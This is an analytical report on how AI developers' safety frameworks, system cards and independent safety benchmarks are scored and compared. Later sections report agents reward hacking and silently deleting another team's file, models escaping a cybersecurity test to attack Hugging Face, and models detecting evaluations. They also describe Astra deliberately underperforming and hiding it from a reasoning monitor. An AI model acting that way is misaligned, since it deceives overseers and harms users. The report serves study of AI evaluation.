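One researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed everything. The researchers also weighted the criteria by how important they thought each one was. A developer can earn full marks on some criteria in more than one way, for example by having outsiders carry out an evaluation that it does not do well itself.

The scale has seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. Between 25% and 75%, a one-level disagreement changes a criterion's score by 25 points. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, that would change the overall score by about 0.4 points, so three such disagreements in the same direction would reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI.

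OpenAI's governance score is 35% in the study's results but 39% in its discussion. For G42 the two figures are 38% and 42%, and for Microsoft 25% and 27%. The higher figures are probably left over from an earlier round of scoring. None of these three companies changed its framework during the study, so if that explanation is right, the researchers changed their scores for the same text by two to four percentage points. With 39% for governance, OpenAI's overall score would be 34.25%, the same as Anthropic's. The study therefore isn't precise enough to show which of the two has the better framework, though it can show that both are well ahead of Cohere.

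Vague wording is especially hard to score. Stelling and colleagues give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will." They say Google DeepMind scored lower than Meta partly because of such language, and they cite a promise about safeguards that uses the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary." But the same promise also earned Google DeepMind 75% on another criterion, checking that safeguards still work. That was the highest score any developer got on that criterion, because the other developers' wording was even vaguer.

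The scale's wording can also mislead readers. The top of the scale describes a developer whose "implementation is exemplary," although the scorers saw only what developers had written. Semafor therefore reported that 100% meant a developer had carried out its safety measures in an exemplary way.

### Why the texts resist a common scale

The three leading developers' frameworks have a similar structure, but they differ in what each developer counts as a risk and how firmly it promises to act. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), a guide to the 2025 versions, compares them and finds the same "bones" under different names. Anthropic has Capability Thresholds, Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels, and OpenAI has High and Critical capabilities in its Tracked Categories.

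Most developers track two to four kinds of risk. Only Google DeepMind covers all four that SaferAI suggests: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI that speeds up AI research. Cohere leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them too immature. SaferAI gave Cohere no more than 10% for justifying what it left out, although most developers give no reason. A grader who agrees with Cohere about the research could have given it a higher score.

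The developers also disagree about how bad a harm has to be. In the 2025 frameworks that SaferAI scored, four of them describe it as follows:

| Developer | Harm the developer wants to prevent | Probability it would accept | SaferAI's score for the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A list of outcomes for each risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Not stated | 75% |
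| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from misuse only | Not stated | 50% |
| OpenAI | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated | At least 50% |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm," without a definition | Not stated | 10% |

An attack that killed 500 people and did little economic damage would be severe by xAI's definition but not by OpenAI's. The scores do not reflect this difference because SaferAI checks whether a developer has drawn a clear line, not whether the line is in the right place. A developer that drew it at a million deaths could score just as well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that a developer can earn credit for a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model before release. Graders would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable before they could grade where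 the line is drawn.

Even thresholds for a single ability are hard to compare. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI's threshold is a generation of progress, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold is a model that is "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates. A model that doubled the pace of research would clearly fall short of OpenAI's threshold. It is unclear whether it would reach Google DeepMind's, although the previous version of that company's framework gave a doubling as an example.

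Promises to pause differ even more, yet SaferAI gave four of them the same score, 50%. OpenAI promises to halt development at its Critical level. Meta would also stop, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Anthropic, in the version SaferAI scored, promised to pause the training of more capable models but was less firm about released ones. xAI writes that it "may" shut a system down temporarily if the risks are "material and unjustifiable." A reader who wants to know which company would actually stop would learn more from the promises than from the scores.

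Meta's condition also makes its promise depend on its competitors. Once another company releases a model that can help with the same attack, Meta's model is no longer unique and the promise no longer applies. Anthropic's framework had a similar clause, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without proper ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that it would then also acknowledge the total risk publicly and press the US government to act.

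If every developer reasons like this, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, replies that fixed thresholds would put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others went ahead. SaferAI marks such clauses down because it grades against an absolute level of risk. A grader who held each company responsible only for the risk it adds might accept them, so the two could interpret the text the same way and still give different scores.

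The frameworks tend to give the least detail where the danger is greatest. Anthropic defined its safeguards in tiers called AI Safety Levels. It described them in detail for level 2, gave only general aims for level 3, and had none for level 4. OpenAI explains how it would secure a model with High capability but gives much less detail for Critical. G42 specifies its safeguards against misuse for its first three levels but not for the fourth. For safeguards against a model that escapes human control, the median score is 6%, and most developers only describe research they plan to do.

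A developer may be sensible to wait before specifying safeguards for a future model, because the best one may not have been invented yet. But an outsider can't tell a developer that is waiting for better science from one that has no plan, so a scorer has to give both the same low mark.

### Broader rubrics and unscored lists

In 2024, when few frameworks existed, Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a simpler method than SaferAI's in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*. A grader gives a framework a letter from A to F on each of seven broad criteria, such as robustness. The researchers did not grade any companies with this rubric.

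Stelling and colleagues object that a developer can't tell from a word like "robustness" what it would have to do to get a better grade. They expect that a framework with a high score on their 65 criteria would also do well on a broader rubric. That is plausible, but they have not tested it, and it could be wrong, because a grader who asks directly whether a framework is robust can mark down a developer that meets every detailed criterion but sets its thresholds far too high. However, two graders may mean different things by "robust". The Future of Life Institute combines the two approaches by having its reviewers look at SaferAI's criteria and then give a single letter grade.

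METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares safety frameworks without scoring them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine components that developers' frameworks tend to share, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, a schedule for evaluations, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the framework. METR first drew up the list in August 2024 from the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR (2025) then checked whether nine newer frameworks contained the same components.

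A list like this can make frameworks look more alike than they are. METR includes the timing and frequency of evaluations among the common elements, but when SaferAI scored the twelve developers on how often they promise to evaluate their models, seven got 10% or less. Anthropic got 100% for tying its evaluations both to fixed intervals and to increases in computing power. These findings are compatible because METR was identifying shared elements, not scoring how much each developer commits to. METR itself warns that the policies can differ substantially. NVIDIA and Cohere, for instance, put more emphasis on the risks of particular uses than on catastrophes alone.

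METR's list is more useful than a score to a lawyer or regulator who wants to know what a framework usually contains, and it involves fewer disputable judgements. But it can't show whether one developer promises more than another.

### Do detailed criteria reward paperwork?

More detailed frameworks seem to score higher on protecting models from theft. Amazon got the highest score, 74%, after filling nearly three pages with details such as the encryption standards it uses. Anthropic and OpenAI each got 40%. These scores are not evidence that Amazon has the best security of the three, though it may well have, because the other two may just have written less.

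Small companies may also find it easy to make ambitious promises. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leaders in AI capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). This could mean that the leaders have something to learn, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that companies with weaker models face less pressure to keep their promises.

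Anthropic's first place is another example. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it with version 3, which drops the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do, and published its reasons at length. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that on balance it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. If so, version 2.2 may have earned credit for a promise that Anthropic would not have kept, and the more honest version 3 would score lower on this criterion.

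Stelling and colleagues have three replies. They chose practices that they think developers should document publicly, so a company that says little has fallen short even if its internal work is good. They regard the legal liability that detailed promises can create as the purpose of a framework, not a reason to be vague. On some criteria, they also give credit for outside audits, which can show that a practice exists even if the company has made no firm public promise about it.

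The first two replies work if the score measures how far outsiders can hold a developer to account, because a missing promise is then a defect whatever happens inside the company. The replies do not help someone who wants to know which developer is safest. The researchers suggest studying whether companies with stronger commitments also have better practices. Until someone does, the scores are best read as a measure of accountability.

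### Are aviation and nuclear power the right model?

Airlines and nuclear plants can set numerical limits on risk because their engineers have decades of data on how parts fail. AI developers have no comparable data. Norvane's rule looked precise, but a tenfold error in one guess was enough to break it. Some critics also argue that rigid commitments can distort a company's assessment of its risks. For example, a company that must pause when a test result passes a fixed number might prefer an easier test.

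Stelling and colleagues agree that their standard is aspirational and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They defend it by arguing that regulators, investors and the public may expect the same assurance from AI developers as from other dangerous industries. Many of the criteria also match practices that had broad support in a 2023 survey of experts. They see the lack of accident data as a reason for more advance planning.

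Stelling and colleagues also distinguish two purposes of a framework. Flexible language and unfinished plans may be appropriate if the framework mainly helps a company to learn, but they are serious faults if outsiders are supposed to use it to hold the company to account, as laws in California and the EU increasingly assume. The paper finds that current frameworks suit the first purpose better, though it does not say which purpose is right.

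The objection is much stronger for risk analysis than for governance. Even a developer that copied every best practice would score only 39% on risk analysis, so a low score there may reflect the state of the science as much as a lack of effort. Inventing a number to satisfy a scorer would be worse than admitting ignorance. For governance, a company can appoint internal auditors and risk committees without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, and banks had both long before anyone trained a large AI model. Yet seven of the twelve developers scored zero for internal audit.

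## Comparing risk assessments and safeguards

A capability threshold has no effect until the developer decides whether a model has reached it, and developers explain those decisions in system cards. The risk from biological weapons is a good one to compare because OpenAI and Anthropic both divide it into two levels. In 2026, both companies placed their strongest models between the two levels.

### Biological risk at OpenAI and Anthropic

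OpenAI's lower level, High, is for a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Its upper level, Critical, is for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do all the engineering without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) rates GPT-6 Astra as High but not Critical. Anthropic's levels are CB-1, for existing weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. Anthropic rated both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 but not CB-2.

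To test whether a model reaches High, OpenAI asks it questions about laboratory work and compares its score with those of human experts. On three of the four tests, the threshold is roughly the 80th-percentile expert score.

| Test | Human baseline | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
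| Errors in published protocols, 108 questions | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 12 experts with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column gives an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer. OpenAI does this because it trains Astra to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal can hide knowledge. Judging from the percentages, Astra got 38 questions right on the tacit knowledge test and refused 16. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before release, leaves out refused questions when scoring its own tests. Its method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. The same answers can therefore be scored as 63%, 86% or 90%, and a developer that reported only the 63% could truthfully say that its model was below the threshold.

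Astra scored above three of the four thresholds when refusals were counted as correct. OpenAI may retire two of those three tests because models are approaching the highest score the tests can measure. Astra would then be above the threshold on one of the two remaining tests and below it on the other.

The tests for Critical instead required Astra to predict experimental results, such as which changes to a virus's shell still let it package its genes, or which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. It missed all four thresholds. On the packaging test it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and on the coronavirus test a version without refusal training scored 0.45 against 0.75. OpenAI set the thresholds for the three newest tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it says choosing them was difficult. None of the four thresholds comes from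 human experts attempting the task.

Anthropic relies more on tests involving people. *CB Threat Models*, a digest of its assessment of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, describes experts probing the model and an uplift trial based on a catastrophic biological scenario. No participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both credible and greatly improved by the model. The model also tended to over-engineer its designs, and could not tell workable approaches from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. The Future of Life Institute's summer index found no uplift trial on any developer's flagship model, so it presumably did not count Mythos Preview as a flagship.

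For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again combined human-run and automated tests, and concluded that the model could not replace the specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need for a novel weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that this conclusion depends heavily on labour-intensive human evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test its reviewers knew of was from May. Human trials test a model's ability to replace experts more directly than protein-behaviour predictions do, but they are slow, and an outsider can't easily repeat them on a competitor's model.

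### What "below the threshold" leaves open

Anthropic believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." It still rates the model below CB-2, because a model reaches that level only if it can substitute for rare experts. OpenAI's Critical level is easier to reach, because a model only has to help an expert develop a novel threat. A model could therefore reach Critical but not CB-2. Whether Mythos 5 is such a model depends on how far its help extends to novel weapons.

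Different evidence would also have changed each company's conclusion. OpenAI publishes numbers, so a reader can see that a packaging score 0.072 higher would have reached one of the four thresholds. But OpenAI calls the thresholds "indicative", so it would not automatically have classified Astra as Critical if the model had reached one. At Anthropic, a credible plan from the uplift trial would have counted heavily, but the final decision rests on judgement. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

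Developers do not treat unclear results consistently. In cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability, and it strengthened its security before it was certain. If Anthropic had applied that rule to Mythos 5, its doubts about CB-2 might have been enough to treat the model as CB-2. OpenAI itself did not apply the rule in biology, where it accepted scores below four provisional thresholds as sufficient grounds for not treating Astra as Critical.

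*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* defines Critical Capability Levels as the points where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. Each level can also have a lower alert threshold, so a model below the critical level may already have reached it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a record kept by a service that tracks companies' documents.

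Shared tests would make comparison easier, and the cyber sections of the cards are starting to use them. OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which measure whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning effort, so the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI also suspects that training data inflated the score. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI then built a private version with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ends. This version measures Astra better, but its results can't be compared with Anthropic's.

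Elicitation is harder to compare than scores. OpenAI says its results are a lower bound, because better prompts, more training or longer runs might bring out more ability. For the Critical biology tests, it also used versions of the model without refusal training, and SecureBio tested one too. Removing refusals does not always raise scores. On a test about the protein SHP2, the version without refusal training scored 0.35 and the ordinary Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI reported the higher figure.

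One test that OpenAI has since retired shows how a low score can mislead. The model had to find the one protein in five that binds to a target, without being told that there was only one. Astra scored 0%, although picking one protein at random would be right a fifth of the time. It may have picked none, or several. A reader who saw only the score and the 30% threshold would have taken the result as strong evidence of safety. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out the number of correct answers from a label in the test's software containing the phrase "single_true."

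Outside testers can make up for what a developer misses if they have enough time. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how easily others could monitor Astra's reasoning, but it could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent and said limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) found that some testers who used to get weeks before a release now get days. A card is of little use for comparison if it names an outside tester but not the hours and access the tester had.

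### Standards for reporting tests

The most detailed proposal for making model cards comparable is STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria in six categories. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) presents the checklist for chemical and biological tests, along with examples of good reporting. It is meant to let outsiders judge the quality of a test, which many reports make impossible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three reports published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

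Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares seven developers in a table. It credits Anthropic with more than ten biological and chemical evaluations of Claude 4 Opus, described over 16 pages with human baselines. It rates the detail on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderate and lists no such evaluations for DeepSeek's R1.

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the research nonprofit FAR.AI asks developers to report results both before and after they apply safeguards. Results without safeguards show what someone who stole the model could do with it, and results with safeguards show what an ordinary user could do. OpenAI's card partly does this for biology, with refusal-adjusted scores and tests of versions without refusals.

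STREAM standardises only how developers describe their tests. A developer could openly report an easy test and a generous threshold and still meet all 28 criteria. Such reporting would still be progress, since Astra's tacit knowledge score could be recalculated only because OpenAI published the number of questions and both percentages.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch asked for something more basic, an explanation of why a result means that a model is safe. In 2025 he set up AISafetyClaims.org to examine individual developers' reports. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results that often looked strong, then concluded that their models were not too dangerous without explaining why. In *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, he gave OpenAI's claim about novices and biological threats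 as an example. He also accused the companies of weak elicitation. Other companies published even less. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but, as AI Lab Watch noted, shared no results. Amazon did the same with its red-teaming of Nova.

OpenAI's 2026 card addresses part of this criticism. It gives the human baseline and the threshold for each High test, and OpenAI no longer claims that the model is harmless to biosecurity. The criticism still applies to the Critical tests, where OpenAI does not show why danger should begin at a score of 0.60 rather than 0.50.

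In the same post, Stein-Perlman also doubted that test results would affect companies' decisions much in practice. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for cybersecurity. After OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical, it encrypted the model's checkpoints, monitored all internal use of the model with tools, and paused work that did not comply.

### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

When developers' own tests are hard to compare, outsiders can run the same tests on everyone's models. *HELM Safety*, a Stanford study by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), tested 24 models on five benchmarks covering risks such as fraud, violence and harassment. Many safety tests already existed, but nobody made sure that the leading models were tested on the same ones. The paper cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used on leading models.

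Two new attempts appeared on 1 December 2026. One came from Artificial Analysis, a company best known for comparing models' intelligence, speed and price. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index that combines the company's versions of four public evaluations (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with its own adversarial test, which checks whether common tricks can overcome a model's refusals.

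A model that refused everything would be perfectly safe by this measure and also useless. The index therefore pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of the same type. It combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, $R$, with the share of harmless requests that it answers, $C$, and gives refusals the greater weight. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is an ordinary weighted average:

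$$S = wR + (1-w)C$$

With a weight of $w = 2/3$ on refusing harmful requests, a model that refuses everything scores 67, while a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones scores 65. With equal weights, they would score 50 and 67.5. The weight determines how much over-refusal lowers a company's score, and a bank and a biology department would want different weights.

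The index covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, including cyberattacks, child abuse, self-harm and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Artificial Analysis left out bias and manipulation because the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends so much on context. This makes the scores easier to defend. However, Artificial Analysis introduces the index by pointing to recent incidents in which models pursued their goals with harmful side effects, and none of the five evaluations is aimed at that behaviour. A model that refused every harmful request could still get full marks even if it sabotaged its user's files.

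Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with whatever filters the developer runs. It tests open-weight models on its own machines without filters, which is realistic because a malicious user wouldn't install one. As a result, a closed model's score reflects both its training and the developer's filters, while an open-weight model's score reflects only its training.

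The index came out with a list of risks that Artificial Analysis wrote with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which also build models. More than twenty other organisations supported the work, including the model developers AI21, NAVER and Reflection. The partners helped to identify which harms matter most, so some of the graded companies influenced what the index covers. That probably changes little for harms as uncontroversial as these, but it will matter more when Artificial Analysis extends the index to manipulation or bias, as it plans to.

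### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

The other December release, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, puts more weight on what models do when they work as agents. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. At the beginning of December, the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models, though most models had results on only some of the benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so developers can't train on them.

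Its most discussed benchmark measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring system without properly doing the job. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios, with five repetitions of each variant. In one of them, an agent has to free up space in a shared store of files. It deletes a large file that another team is still using, and finishes without reporting it. Selected results are:

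| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

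With only 25 scenarios, small differences between models could be due to chance. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to that of Sol or Gemini 4 Neon. The gap between these three models and Grok is far too wide to be due to chance.

The ranking of models changes with the benchmark. Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that open models did worst, but on reward hacking the two worst were closed models from xAI and Google. The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

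Gray Swan also measures how often attackers get past the safeguards against biological misuse. Individual attempts succeeded 2.9% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, the probability that at least one of fifty would get past Astra's safeguards would be $1 - 0.971^{50}$, or about 77%.

Attempts are not independent, however, as a third December test shows. Arena, the company behind the leaderboard that the Future of Life Institute uses to choose developers, took 735 harmful requests from real conversations and gave each to 15 open-weight models five times. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. The weakest model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs. If the runs had been independent, it would have carried out about 95% of the requests at least once in five tries. It carried out only 68.3%, because it complied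 repeatedly with some requests and consistently refused others. Readers therefore need both a score per attempt and a score for persistent attackers, since they can't calculate one from the other.

Arena also found that models often acted before they refused, so a test based only on the final answer would count some of these runs as safe. When models began by using a tool, they went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when they began with text.

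*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) tested four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with a chemical, biological or cyber attack. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. A dollar figure is easier to interpret than a percentage because it gives some idea of who could afford the attack, but it can drop suddenly if somebody publishes a working method.

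Weak safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro would matter less if Google is right that the model had not reached the critical level for cyberattacks. Two of the companies may therefore be equally safe with very different safeguards if their risk assessments are sound, which can't be determined from uniform tests of safeguards.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. It also supported the risk list that Artificial Analysis published and is working with NVIDIA on 12 more benchmarks. Five of the tracker's nine risk areas closely match the five on that list. If the two gradings agree in future, that may be partly because they started from the same ideas.

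### Model scores and company practice

A uniform test gives every model the same questions and conditions, which a comparison of system cards cannot do. However, it grades models rather than companies. Google's models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a grade for Google would depend on whether it was based on the best model, the most popular or the worst. FAR.AI argues for the worst, since an attacker can choose which model to use.

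Someone testing a finished product also cannot observe many of the practices that matter. OpenAI has the best reward-hacking score on the tracker, yet in July its models escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tests of released models don't measure how well a company contains models it is still developing, though OpenAI's low score in December may partly reflect what it learned from the incident.

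Another difficulty is that a safety test can reward general ability. The agent that deleted another team's file may have been careless, or may not have understood that the file was in use. A more capable agent would make the second mistake less often, even if its developer had done no extra safety work. The tracker's results partly fit this explanation. Opus 5.5 cheats less than Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models cheat far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But newer models also have newer safety training, and it is hard for outsiders to separate the two causes. Arena's ranking is a partial counterexample, because the model that complied least, at 3.6%, was Inkling 2 Small, which its developer does not present as its largest.

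Artificial Analysis plots its safety scores against its intelligence scores. This is the right place to start, because readers can compare models of similar ability and see which developer did better. A grade for safety practice should reward a developer for how far its model's safety score exceeds the trend for models of similar ability.

More capable models can also be harder to assess. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at resisting attacks and staying within its instructions, but also better at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. An index that measured only refusals would show the improvement but not the added difficulty of assessing the model.

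### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests rely on a model behaving the same way in testing as in use, an assumption that is getting weaker. Within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising an evaluation to doing so nearly as often as American models, according to Neo Research findings reported by Chow (2026) in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as another model that recognises evaluations.

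Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use, where an agent comes across a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations. A test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, whereas the usual fear is that models behave well only while someone is watching.

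Hsu and Arnesen think the gap comes from the models' guesses about the purpose of a test, since it was largest for the models that most often guessed wrong. Telling agents only that they were being evaluated did not change their scores significantly. Telling them what the test was for moved their scores substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect.

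In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the instructions of a task that tempts models to cheat. The share of runs with cheating fell from 34% to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the added line said that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour", which revealed the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

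peralice's own benchmark has Fable 5.2 cheating about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, while Gray Swan has them tied at 4.1%. The tests use different scenarios, so the rates need not match, but a buyer choosing between the two models would get different advice. If Fable 5.2 recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests of its honesty, its real rate of cheating may be higher than 4.1%. If it behaves like the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied, the real rate may be lower. Nobody can apply a standard correction without knowing which is the case.

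Deliberate underperformance would be worse, because it could invalidate the capability tests used to decide whether a model needs strong safeguards. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra tried this on its own, OpenAI writes, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." Astra underperformed only when instructed, so the results are evidence that it can do this but not that it tends to.

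Keeping test questions private does not solve the problem, since a model can recognise a test setting without having seen the questions. The best available check is to compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. OpenAI has begun to track the difference. Outsiders can't make this comparison themselves because the records of real use belong to the developers.

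## Tracking promises and disclosure over time

Outsiders can compare what an AI developer promised with what it later published, even though they can't see how its models behave in real use. The comparison requires only dated documents. Several groups have made such comparisons, either for specific promises to governments or for disclosure in general.

### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined later. Their promises included having outsiders attack their models before release, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on capabilities and risks. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the White House text. It scores all 16 companies on each indicator, based on what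 they had published themselves up to 31 December 2024, for a total of 480 scores.

Companies met 53% of the indicators on average. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 (83%), and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, met four (13%). The seven original signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The study gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual company scores. Three companies met two of the three indicators and two met one, for a total of 8 points out of a possible 48.

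A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, so a company could have protected its model weights well without disclosing how. Companies could also earn points for doing very little. Those that make no audio or images passed the watermarking indicators automatically, which helped give watermarking the highest average score, 92%. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. All 16 also reported what their models can do, which any company selling a product would do anyway.

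Wang and colleagues did not score the companies' conduct before July 2023. The 53% therefore measures how closely the companies' public record matched their promises, but not how much the promises changed what the companies did.

### What a yes-or-no question gains

Checklist scoring leaves less room for disagreement than panel review. A scorer only decides whether a company has published a particular fact, and every item counts the same, while a panel reviewer judges how good a policy is and how much it matters. Two scorers working separately agreed on 75.6% of the White House scores. On Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses the same kind of question, agreement was 85.2% in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025.

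These figures look better than they are, because two people guessing at random would agree on about half of all yes-or-no questions. A standard correction is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If scorers say yes about as often as the final scores suggest, $p_e$ is roughly 0.50 for the White House study and 0.52 for Stanford's 2025 edition. That makes $\kappa$ about 0.51 for the former and 0.78 for the latter. Wording probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues had to work with vague government text, such as a promise to "protect children", while the Stanford team wrote its own questions.

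The researchers who scored companies on their White House commitments initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company. If each of those could have gone either way, a company's score would typically vary by 4.5 percentage points, which is more than the 3.3 points between OpenAI and second-placed Anthropic. The researchers settled every disagreement by discussion, but another team might have settled some differently.

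A checklist also can't show when a company's actions conflict. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, whatever else the company did. Applying that rule to every company makes the scores more reliable, but it doesn't make Meta's score on this item a good measure of how well it protects children.

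### The Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks with red lines. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed their promise to halt models that present extreme risks but said regulation would have to back it up. More companies signed later, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

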